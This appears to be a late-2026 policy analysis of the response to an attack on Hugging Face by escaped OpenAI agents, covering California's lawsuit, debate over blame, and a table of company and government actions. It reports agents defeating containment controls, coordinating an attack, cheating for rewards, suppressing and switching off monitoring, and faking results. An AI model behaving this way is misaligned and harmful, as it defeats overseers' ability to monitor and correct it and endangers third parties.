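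OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had cooperated with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

He is right that OpenAI is not alone. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google's happened in May, but the company confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper asked. If Google had disclosed them immediately, other companies would have had a warning before July. However, Meta blamed a misconfigured test for giving its model internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents defeated controls meant to stop them.

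An escape to the internet was foreseeable by June, because one had already happened. It was less obvious that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack another company, so calling the whole attack "entirely foreseeable" goes too far.

Bonta wants fines of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

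California had a financial reason to leave the AI industry alone. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is some evidence that officials will act against a profitable industry, at least when voters are worried.

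### Dangerous AI or careless people

Some security experts think that talk of rogue AI distracts from ordinary negligence. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, cites Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who says that humans, not the AI, designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and decided to continue after the warning signs.

OpenAI's own findings give him considerable support. In a later test, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software setup that its public chatbot uses. Stopping the tests in June would probably also have prevented the attack.

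But OpenAI also found a problem in how it had trained the model most responsible. During training, agents sometimes earned rewards by cheating, and the more elaborate kinds of cheating became more common. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 (out of 898 in the test) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A better-sealed environment would not change these habits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers therefore doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

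Thomas explains better than the researchers why this attack succeeded, but they give a better reason to worry about the next one. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that some agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A company whose agents can do that can follow Thomas's advice and still lose control.

METR wants outsiders to investigate the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Such investigations would be useful whichever explanation is right, because they would show how often careful security is enough.

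President Trump has dismissed calls for restrictions. Axios reported in September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His adviser David Sacks called a later proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can often afford to comply with regulation that smaller rivals can't. It is a reason to examine Amodei's proposal carefully, but it doesn't make the attack on Hugging Face less alarming.

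### What companies and governments did

The responses up to early December 2026 differ in how far they bind anyone, and several were not responses to the attack at all.

| Date | Action | Binding force | Did the attack prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Voluntary | Partly |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | None | Unclear |
| 25 September | US announces AI talks with China | An agreement to talk | Unclear |
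| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | Indirectly |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary | Unclear |
| 30 September | Official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) probe | Could lead to binding orders | No, it began earlier |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Binding if the state wins | Yes |
| 18 November | California publishes proposals for AI rules | None yet | Partly at most |
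| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | Voluntary | No, according to Amodei |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Law | No, the state finalised it earlier |

OpenAI made the most direct changes. It locked away the model most responsible for the attack and moved staff to safety work. It also began to require software that reads its more capable models' reasoning during training and testing. Its August pause covered one kind of training for models it planned to release, and OpenAI said the pause had caused significant costs and delays. It paused partly because of the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. In September it delayed a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

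Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next major model from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Smaller research projects continued during the pause and made up for some of the delay (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)).

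Amodei argues that only a law would make everybody comply. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators working within companies, and to let the government halt dangerous projects. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. Bonta's complaint quotes a more urgent warning from some current and former OpenAI employees, who see a "meaningful risk" that AI progress will very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Their warning has no legal force, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to claim later that nobody inside the company saw the danger.

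The federal government's responses were weaker. The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The talks with China include a channel for reporting AI incidents, similar to the notification convention adopted after Chernobyl, except that the convention is a treaty. The FTC has enforcement powers, but Axios reported that its inquiry into AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

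States moved faster, mostly by using existing laws, so officials did not have to wait for legislatures to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

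The attack may lead to new laws. The California proposals would let the state order emergency shutdowns and limit how far AI systems can improve themselves. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on them with legislators from January. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes these proposals and two new bills in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think a state is more likely than Congress to act quickly. They trace much of the recent alarm to evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, so if the proposals became law, the attack would be only part of the reason.

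The attack got more than a token response, since it led one company to accept costly delays and one large state to go to court. But almost five months later, about as long as governments took to adopt the Chernobyl conventions, the new rules that would bind every developer were still proposals. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether their new safeguards work, because a few months without a known attack could mean that the safeguards succeeded, that no agent seriously tried to escape, or that an attack has gone unnoticed.
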